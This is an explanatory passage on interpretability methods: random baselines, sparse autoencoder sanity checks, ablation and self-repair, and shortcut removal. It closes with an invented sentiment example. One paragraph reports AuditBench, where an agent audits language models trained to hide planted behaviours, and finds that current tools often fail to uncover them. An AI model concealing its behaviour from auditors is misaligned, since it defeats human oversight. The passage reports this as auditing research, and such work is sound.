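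Take a network that might add numbers by the Clock or the Pizza method. Suppose we copy the part of its state that holds the sum, and the answer follows the source 98% of the time. If none of 100 random networks comes close, then $p = 1/101$, or about 0.01. But a Pizza network would probably also score about 98%, since both methods compute the angle of the sum. What matters for choosing between them is the ratio

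$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{Clock})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{Pizza})},$$

and here it is about 1. More random networks would lower the p-value without changing this ratio at all.

A better control is a network that solves the same kind of task in another way. Zhong and colleagues used a network with fixed attention as this control for the Clock, and Wu and colleagues used networks that add modulo 53 for the coset account. The modulo-53 networks exposed a weakness in the interventions behind the coset account. A random network could not have exposed it, because it has no accuracy above chance for an intervention to reduce.

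Failing to beat a random network doesn't refute the claim that a trained network implements an algorithm. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, a flexible alignment map gave random language models a perfect score. A trained model can only tie with that score, even if it implements the algorithm.

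## Do features from sparse autoencoders pass these controls?

Most of the features so far came from a search for a concept that the researcher had chosen in advance. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers first extract thousands of features from a network's internal states and then try to work out what each one means. The method assumes that a network represents more concepts than its states have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few of these directions at a time. An SAE approximates each state $x$ as a sum of such directions:

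$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j.$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the directions in a learned dictionary, $b$ is a constant, and $z_j$ is how much of direction $j$ the state contains. The SAE's encoder computes the amounts $z_j$, and its decoder stores the directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the amounts at zero. Each direction and its amounts form one feature, which is active wherever its amount is above zero.

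To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A language model then uses this description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score. This automates the reading of top examples. When Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators read top examples themselves, they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons.

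### Random networks with readable features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A second version kept the trained word vectors, and a third was the model before training. For a case where labelling should fail, they used the trained model but gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred.

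Each label was scored by marking some tokens in a passage and asking a language model whether these were the tokens that activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and its random versions overlapped, while the scores for the case designed to fail were near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained network.

One possible reason is that text already has the structure that an SAE looks for. Suppose that the input vectors are sums of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. If a layer multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$, the result is

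$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the amounts in $z$ are the same and still mostly zero. An SAE could therefore find a feature in a random network that is accurately labeled "the word 'river'", even though the feature describes the input rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which explanation matters more.

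The trained and random networks did differ in how many distinct tokens activated each feature. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a feature's activity,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise, so their features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, though, because it was also high in the case designed to fail. An abstract feature needs to respond to many words that have something in common.

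### Most of the true features are missing

A random network shows which features exist without training, but not whether an SAE finds the right features in a trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began by testing this on artificial states whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each state from about 20 of them. They then trained four common types of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

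They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average state. When all directions were equally common, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. For one of these types, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the dictionary. These SAEs must have approximated the states with the wrong directions. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features in each state, found 99.9% of the true directions.

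In a more realistic version, the directions ranged in frequency from about 1 in 16 states to about 1 in 300,000. Each of the four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of the directions account for nearly 60% of the activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of a typical state even if it has missed most of the directions.

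### Dictionaries that can hardly learn

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three crippled versions:

- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. The SAE can learn only when to use each one.
- A *frozen encoder* responds to random patterns in the state. The SAE can learn the thresholds for activity and the direction that each feature adds.
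- A *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions and may adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If a measure can show that an SAE has found meaningful features, the ordinary SAE should score much higher on it than these. Korznikov and colleagues used two tests besides reconstruction and labelling. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test copies selected features from "Tokyo" into "Paris", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan and whether it still answers other questions correctly, such as which language people in Paris speak. The score is the average of the two parts.

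These are the results for one type of SAE in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the baselines score 0.87 against the ordinary SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matches the ordinary SAE on all three. The frozen encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

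The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to some other direction that training favours. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional states typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so training can still change the directions a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which roughly halves that 0.6, the editing score fell only to 0.681, compared with 0.554 for completely random directions.

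That last score is close to the 0.5 an edit would get by doing nothing, which is the average of 0 for changing the country and 1 for leaving everything else alone. In a Llama model, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. The two scores are close because neither SAE edits well there, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether learned features are better than random ones.

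Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, with three training runs for each SAE. The ordinary SAE was significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 of editing. The claim that random dictionaries do just as well is therefore too strong. But a probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence of a meaningful feature when random directions reach 0.69. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will separate the texts by luck.

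Testing features one at a time could be unfair to an SAE, which may represent a concept by a group of features, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the best five features. The ordinary SAE's lead over the best frozen version grew in five of six comparisons but never exceeded 8%. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that researchers label and edit features one at a time, which would make little sense if only groups had meaning. They present all this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

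### Does removing a feature have the predicted effect?

In the preprint *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers chose features by their association with a concept and then checked whether removing them affected that concept. They trained SAEs on two layers in each of two small Pythia models. A "concept" was a token that comes next more often than usual when the feature is active, and enrichment measures how many times more often. For example, if "York" is the next token at 1 in 1,000 positions overall, but at 50 in 1,000 positions where a feature is active, the feature's enrichment is 50. A feature passed the association test if its enrichment was above 4.

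This test rejected all 16 nulls, which were random directions, features with scrambled coordinates, features with added noise and features that were almost never active. They were easy to reject because none had an enrichment above 1.2. Even the features with added noise were that low, although the original features had enrichments between 137 and 187.

The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and subtracted each one's contribution while the model read new text. They compared the rise in the model's prediction error where the concept was the correct next token, $\Delta L_C$, with the rise elsewhere, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$:

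$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\big[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\big]}.$$

The denominator of $S_f$ is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference. A feature counted as supported if $S_f$ exceeded 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Suppose that removing a feature raises the error by 0.30 before "York" and by 0.02 elsewhere, a difference of 0.28. If the standard error is 0.1, the score is 2.8 and the feature is supported. If the standard error were 0.2, the same difference would give a score of 1.4, and the feature would not be supported.

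Removing any active feature might do some damage, so the researchers matched each selected feature with three controls from the same layer. The controls were active about as often and as strongly but were associated with other tokens. The researchers removed these too and measured the effect on the selected feature's concept. Of the 405 features they could test this way, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. Enrichment is therefore good evidence that a feature has a specific effect, but more than half the features failed the test.

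### How many effects did the test miss?

Some of those features may have had the predicted effect without the test detecting it. If false alarms are rare, as the result for the controls suggests, the share of supported features is roughly

$$\text{share supported} \approx \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share},$$

where the sensitivity is the proportion of real effects that the test detects. To estimate it, the researchers used a positive control. For each concept, they calculated the direction in the model's state that raises the token's score fastest. Removing that direction should damage the prediction of that token more than other predictions.

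In the larger model, removing these directions often failed to damage the chosen token more than the others. In one layer, 93% of the removals damaged it less, so the directions couldn't be used to measure the test's sensitivity. They worked in the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of them and supported 40% of the SAE features. If the sensitivity for SAE features is also 90%, the true share is about 44%. But the directions were chosen for their effect on the token, and ordinary features may have weaker effects. If the sensitivity for SAE features is only 50%, the true share is 80%.

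The answer also depends on the intervention. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% had the predicted effect, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. In total, 70% of the features had support from at least one of the two interventions. The researchers didn't run matched controls for activation, so some of the increase over ablation alone may come from effects that are not specific to the concept.

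They had written down their analysis before the first run with matched controls but changed much of it after seeing the result. For example, they redefined a feature's concept as the next token instead of the current one and changed how they removed features. The first run supported 46% of the features and 7% of the controls, so the main finding doesn't depend on these changes.

### Training the autoencoder again

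If a feature belongs to the network, a second SAE trained on the same network should learn it too. Paulo and Belrose report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a possible explanation from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features tend to lie in small subspaces that do recur across seeds. Two SAEs may then recover the same plane in the network's states but divide it along different axes.

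Ghosh and colleagues tested in their preprint whether more data makes the features more reproducible. They compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched one in the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data still reconstructed the model's states almost as well as the reference. This experiment varied the amount of data, so it doesn't measure how much two SAEs differ when only their seeds differ. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features must converge as the data grows if all the best dictionaries contain the same features, but nobody knows whether that condition holds for real networks.

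A preprint on image encoders, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, goes further and compares what the matched features do. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, and paired each sampled feature with its match in every other SAE. Li then removed the feature and, separately, its match. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the resulting changes in the encoder's output, the pair passes if

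$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. This means that the two changes may differ by at most half the size of the first.

Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. These controls are weak, since a random direction will hardly ever agree with a learned one. A stricter control used SAEs trained on random data with the same correlations as the encoder's real states, and at most 1 of 2,560 pairs passed. The agreement between trained SAEs therefore depends on more than those correlations.

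Matching directions are not enough for two features to have the same effect, because they may be active on different parts of an image. Li shows that the mismatch between what the two features add to the layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of their activity across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. Two equally strong features with almost the same direction ($c = 0.98$) but only moderately similar activity ($\rho = 0.6$) have a mismatch of 0.82, far above 0.25. Using this mismatch to predict which pairs would pass gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images.

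The share that recurs also depends on the researcher's choices. In one layer of one encoder, 41% of the pairs passed when the dictionary had 6,144 features and 70% when it had half as many. Li tested only image encoders, so the figures for language models might be quite different.

### Limiting false discoveries

Someone who checks thousands of features for a link to sentiment will find some by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the selected features. The method gives each feature a synthetic partner, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the labels.

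Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features in one layer of a small Pythia model, using 4,096 labelled examples from film reviews. A classifier had to predict whether each text was positive from the features and their knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gave to feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gave to the knockoff, the feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

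A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it. The number of features that lose by at least some margin $t$ therefore estimates how many useless features win by at least $t$. To limit the false discovery rate to 10%, one chooses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

The margin was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 can have lost by that much. The rule adds one to the number of losses before dividing by the number of passes, so 11 losses give 12/129, about 9%, while 12 losses would give 13/129, just over the 10% limit.

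Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. There is some support for the claim about the quarter, but the claim about the rest does not follow, because the procedure limits false discoveries and not the number of informative features it misses. The 10% limit also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the features well. The knockoffs are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE features are often exactly zero, and one of the selected features was active on only 5% of the inputs.

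Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would test only whether a feature helps predict the labels. The network may not use a feature that passes, just as it may not use information that a probe finds, and some features of a random network might pass too.

### Four standards for one feature

The studies hold features to different standards, and a feature that meets one can fail another:

| Standard | What the studies found | What may still be wrong |
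| --- | --- | --- |
| It looks interpretable | Labels often fit features of random networks and soft-frozen dictionaries almost as well | The network may not have learned the feature |
| It beats a random baseline | Ordinary SAEs usually beat frozen ones, often by little; 129 of 512 features beat their knockoffs by the required margin | The network may not use the feature |
| It has the predicted effect | Ablation supported 45% of strongly enriched features, with uncertain sensitivity | Another SAE may divide the same effect among different features |
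| It recurs | 12–70% of matched features in image encoders had nearly the same effect | The label may be wrong |

None of these studies applied all four standards to the same features. Li tried to connect the last standard to the first by checking whether features that recur also keep their names, but could name too few features from the available object annotations to tell.

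## What must be shown before a feature is called spurious?

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction in a language model represents sentiment, and a critic replies that the direction is spurious. The critic might mean that it is an artefact of the analysis, or that it is a shortcut cue that the model uses. Evidence for one of these claims often counts against the other, because showing that the model relies on a feature also shows that the feature is not an artefact.

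A researcher who claims that a model uses a feature must provide evidence first. If their only evidence is a probe that predicts sentiment from a direction in the model's activations, a critic can fairly call the claim that the model uses this direction unsupported, without running any experiments. Calling the direction spurious is a further claim about the model or the method, and it needs its own evidence because it could be false.

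### Finding no effect

Critics often remove a feature, see little change in the output, and conclude that the model doesn't use it, but the measurement may be too noisy to support that conclusion. Suppose the original claim predicts that removal lowers the log odds of the right answer by 0.4, and the critic measures a fall of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so the result is compatible with both the claim and no effect. With 16 times as many prompts, the standard error would be 0.05. If the measured fall stayed at 0.1, the interval would then be about 0 to 0.2, which rules out 0.4.

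Even a precise result close to zero can mislead, because other parts of the network may compensate for what the critic removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this by giving a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured in two ways how each layer affected the score of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that score. The total effect is how much the score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

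For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer could also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 18's attention, layer 20's attention contributed more to the answer. Later MLP layers that normally lower the answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

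McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that would hide a component's effect. Suppose a component has the value $x = 4$ in an ordinary run, and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the value of a later component. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = 4$ and becomes 4 if someone removes $x$. In erasure, $f$ always equals $-x$. The table adds a third case, in which the output does not depend on $x$ and $f$ alone supplies the 4.

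| Case | Ordinary output | Output without $x$ | Output without $x$, with $f$ held at its ordinary value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-repair | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Output ignores $x$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Removing $x$ changes nothing in any of these cases. Holding $f$ fixed reveals an effect in the first two, self-repair and erasure, but doesn't distinguish them. Under self-repair, $x$ supplies the entire answer in ordinary runs, whereas under erasure it never influences the output. A critic who says the network doesn't use $x$ is therefore wrong in the self-repair case. To tell the two apart, one has to look at $f$ in an ordinary run, where it is 0 under self-repair and −4 under erasure.

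### How much of the repair comes from the ablation?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, using text like that on which the models were trained. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

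Self-repair after a head is ablated has been found in models of many sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. A critic therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of every effect, say 70%, is hidden.

Some of the repair needs no backup component. Before a transformer turns its final state into scores, it divides the state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so this division amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the removal of a head in the last layer,

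$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

For example, suppose the right answer's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

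So some self-repair is a side effect of the ablation. The experimenter can reduce it by keeping the scaling factor at its ordinary value, or by replacing the head's output with its output on other text instead of zeros. Rushing and Nanda also point out that researchers looking for circuits usually need to know only whether a component matters, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. Partial compensation will rarely hide those few, so a small ablation effect is still some evidence that a component is unimportant, though weaker evidence than it seems.

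Layers can also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The vectors that neighbouring layers add to the state have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors would average 0. The pattern is absent early in training, and a layer reverses more when the previous layer has written more.

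Removing a feature from one layer's output may also shrink the next layer's correction, which makes the feature seem less important. But that correction may have been removing the feature all along. In that case, a critic would be right that the feature hardly reaches the output, but wrong to claim that the analysis invented it.

### What the critic has to show

To show that a feature is an artefact, a critic needs an alternative explanation of the result that made the feature look real. "The method is unreliable" is too vague because it is compatible with any outcome. The alternative must lead to a different prediction from the original claim. For instance, if the critic thinks that a component does nothing and the defender thinks that a backup replaces it, the critic can remove the backup by itself and then remove both. In the self-repair case above, removing $f$ alone leaves the output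 at 4, and removing both gives 0. If the output does not depend on $x$, it is 0 in both cases.

The critic also needs a positive control, to check that the test can detect a genuine feature. *Pando* (2026) provides 720 language models that could serve as controls, each fine-tuned to follow a known decision rule over ten input fields. If a test can't find the field that one of these models uses, its failure to find a feature elsewhere is weak evidence against that feature. However, success on these models may not carry over to others, because it is unclear whether results for behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning apply to behaviours that arise naturally (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026).

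Finally, the critic needs a result on natural inputs. Ablation, like patching, can put a network into a state that no input produces, so a genuine feature may fail a test under conditions that never occur in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues' case against a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small meets all these requirements. They tested a prediction of a specific alternative (the dormant pathway), used a direction in the residual stream as a positive control, and checked how the activations vary on ordinary sentences.

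### When the network relies on the wrong cue

Showing that a feature is a shortcut cue requires a different argument, because the critic agrees that the feature is real. Lee and colleagues recall a well-known case in which models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets for this task, models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, so they must have picked up some property of single sentences that happened to correlate with the answer.

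To show that a network relies on such a cue, one has to establish four things:

1. The network represents the cue, so that one can predict the cue from its internal state.
2. The network uses the cue in ordinary runs. Changing the cue while leaving everything else alone changes the answer.
3. The cue doesn't determine the right answer.
4. Removing the cue's influence changes the network's errors on inputs where the cue and the right answer disagree.

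The third point is about the task, so no measurement of the network can settle it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag in an X-ray of a hand. It takes medical knowledge to judge that the tag has no bearing on the age of the patient's bones. In other tasks, it is harder to decide whether a feature is spurious. The word "awful" doesn't strictly determine that a review is negative, but few people would object to a classifier that uses it.

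A suspicious correlation in the training data doesn't show that a model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026), a preprint, describes a system that searches a text dataset for surface patterns that predict the labels, then tests whether a trained classifier exploits them. On a sentiment task, the classifier exploited none of the patterns the system had found, and trying to remove their influence didn't help.

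A test that removes a cue also needs a matched control. In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026), also a preprint, a language model predicts whether an immune receptor will bind to its target, using evidence from five software tools. The audit first finds which tool's output contains patterns that give away the answer. It then deletes those patterns and, as a separate control, deletes other material. If performance drops a lot when the patterns are deleted but stays stable in the control, the model probably relies on the shortcut. But deleting the patterns may also have removed other signals correlated with the cue, or made the input unusual.

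### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a way to remove a shortcut from inside a network. They trained a classifier, built on a small Pythia model, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning profession or gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

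Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Using sparse autoencoders, find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data. There were 67.
2. Read the passages on which each feature is most active, and the words whose probability it changes, and judge whether it is relevant to profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 to be irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
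3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data.

No step uses labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses. The results include how often the classifier's answer matches the person's profession, $p$, and how often it matches the person's gender, $g$, where "professor" counts as matching "male" and "nurse" as matching "female". If the classifier ignored gender, $g$ would be about 50%. Since the four groups are the same size, we can also work out its accuracy on the biographies that fit the training pattern and on those that break it:

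$$\text{fits} = p + g - \tfrac12, \qquad \text{breaks} = p - g + \tfrac12.$$

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy where gender fits the pattern | Accuracy where gender breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

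The original classifier was nearly always right about male professors and female nurses, but wrong about three quarters of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT greatly improved accuracy on the second group and slightly reduced it on the first, where gender had been a useful guide. This is what we would expect if the removed features gave the classifier a shortcut. If they had carried general information about profession, removing them should have reduced accuracy for both groups.

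Marks and colleagues also removed 55 features chosen with the help of the balanced labels, and profession accuracy was again 88.5%. They take this as evidence that their own judgments were highly informative. But any two selections of 55 from the same 67 features share at least 43, so similar results were likely. Stronger evidence is that accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0% after removing the features they chose by judgment, compared with 62.9% after removing those chosen with the labels. Removing 55 random features from the circuit would show more directly how much the judgments mattered.

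The experiment supports a claim about the 55 features as a group, and some of them may have nothing to do with gender. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance, but this test wasn't blind, because the researchers who judged the features had built the gender shortcut into the data.

Later work has mostly changed the method for finding the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised in rare concepts and reported a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for connections between features by regression on recorded activations, without interventions. They report comparable accuracy on a task of this kind with much less computation. Regression can suggest which features form a shortcut, but showing that the network relies on them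 still requires removing them and examining the errors.

### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether someone who doesn't know what to look for would notice a shortcut. They trained image classifiers on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background appeared with one particular class. To check that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the classifier did not assign to that class and counted how often the classifier's prediction switched to the class. They used classifiers that switched more than 85% of the time as shortcut models, and ones that switched less than 10% of the time as normal models.

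They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For models that estimate bone age, gradient maps on images with the tag scored 0.65 for the shortcut model and 0.56 for the normal model, which ignores the tag. For dog breeds, the normal model scored higher than the shortcut model, 0.76 to 0.71. A map that highlights a tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it.

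Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without one. On such images, the gradient maps of the two bone-age models had a similarity of 0.37, which Adebayo and colleagues would class as weak. But a person with only one model can't see this difference, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even on images that had it.

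They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the shortcut model's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation gave it a median of 3, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Among people warned about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 with only one method, which measures how much the model's answer depends on concepts the user names in advance.

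*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may detect shortcuts nobody knew about.

More recently, *AuditBench* (2026) tested how well an AI agent could use various tools to uncover behaviours that researchers had planted in language models and trained the models to hide. On models trained in one way, tools that read the internal activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained in another way, nine of the twelve tools tested made the agent less successful than it was with no special tools. The best tools used only the models' inputs and outputs. Failing to find a shortcut with today's interpretability tools is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

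### Five claims about a feature

Much of the argument over whether a feature is "real" comes from treating several claims as one. They need different evidence, and different results would defeat them:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The concept is decodable from the state | A probe predicts it on new inputs much better than a probe trained on shuffled labels | On new inputs, the probe does no better than the shuffled one |
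| Changing the feature is sufficient to change the answer | Interventions on new inputs have the predicted effect | Random changes of the same size work equally well |
| The network uses the feature in ordinary runs | Removing it from ordinary states changes the output, if necessary with backups held fixed, and the effect passes through parts that are normally active | A test that can detect such effects finds none, or the effect needs a route that is normally inactive |
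| The feature is specific to the concept | It follows the concept on inputs where related properties differ from it, and removing it leaves other abilities alone | It follows one of the related properties, or its removal does similar damage elsewhere |
| The feature is stable | It keeps its meaning and effect with other data and other random seeds | It changes its meaning or disappears |

A result that refutes one claim about a feature often doesn't refute others. A parasite feature can be sufficient to change the answer even though the network never uses it that way, and that may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. This particular network may still use an unstable feature. Lee and colleagues mention a refusal feature that researchers had found in a model's activations on chat-style text. The feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text, which limits the claim to chats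 but doesn't show that the feature was an artefact there.

### An imagined sentiment direction

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the middle layer of a language model and claims that it encodes the sentiment of film reviews. The model has to complete each review with "great" or "terrible". The numbers that follow are invented.

The sign of the state's coordinate along the direction matches the sentiment of 92% of new reviews. With shuffled labels, the same method reaches 51%. The best of 100 untrained networks reaches 74%, so the p-value for this comparison is 1/101, or about 0.01. Sentiment can therefore be decoded from the state, and training increased the accuracy.

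Next, the researcher copies the direction from negative reviews into positive ones. This raises the log odds of "terrible" over "great" by 5.1 on average. Copying the whole state raises them by 5.4, so the direction's effect is no larger than the whole state's. Changes of the same size along random directions raise them by 0.1. These results support the claim that changing the feature is enough to change the answer.

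A critic now removes the direction from the states of positive reviews by replacing each state's coordinate along it with that of a randomly chosen review. The log odds of "great" fall only from 3.0 to 2.4. The critic concludes that the model hardly uses the direction and that the patching result was an artefact.

The researcher repeats the removal while holding all later components at their ordinary values, and the log odds fall to 1.2. The direct effect is therefore a drop of 1.8, and later components restore 1.2 of it when they are not held fixed. Those components add just 0.1 to the log odds in ordinary runs and 1.3 after the removal. If they had been erasing the direction's effect, their ordinary contribution would have been strongly negative, so the critic was wrong and the model does use the direction.

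But in this imagined dataset, most reviews of comedies are positive and most reviews of horror films are negative. To find out whether the direction is specific to sentiment, the researcher separates the reviews that fit this pattern from those that break it:

| Reviews | Share of the data | Direction matches sentiment | Model correct | Model correct without the direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
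| Positive comedy, negative horror | 90% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Negative comedy, positive horror | 10% | 42% | 71% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 91.7% |

When sentiment and genre disagree, the direction matches sentiment only 42% of the time and genre the other 58%. The figure was 92% in the first test mostly because such reviews are rare. Removing the direction makes the model better on these reviews and worse on the rest, as SHIFT did with gender. Removing random directions changes each accuracy by at most one percentage point. Genre doesn't determine whether a review is positive, so the critic now has good evidence for the other charge, that the model uses genre as a shortcut.

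Finally, the researcher repeats the search on five new samples of film reviews and finds nearly the same direction each time. Four of five networks trained from other seeds have a direction with a similar effect. The researcher has to establish this by intervention because different networks don't share coordinates. But the original direction matches sentiment only 57% of the time on restaurant reviews. These results fit the claim that the model uses this direction when it completes film reviews, and that the direction carries a mixture of sentiment and genre.
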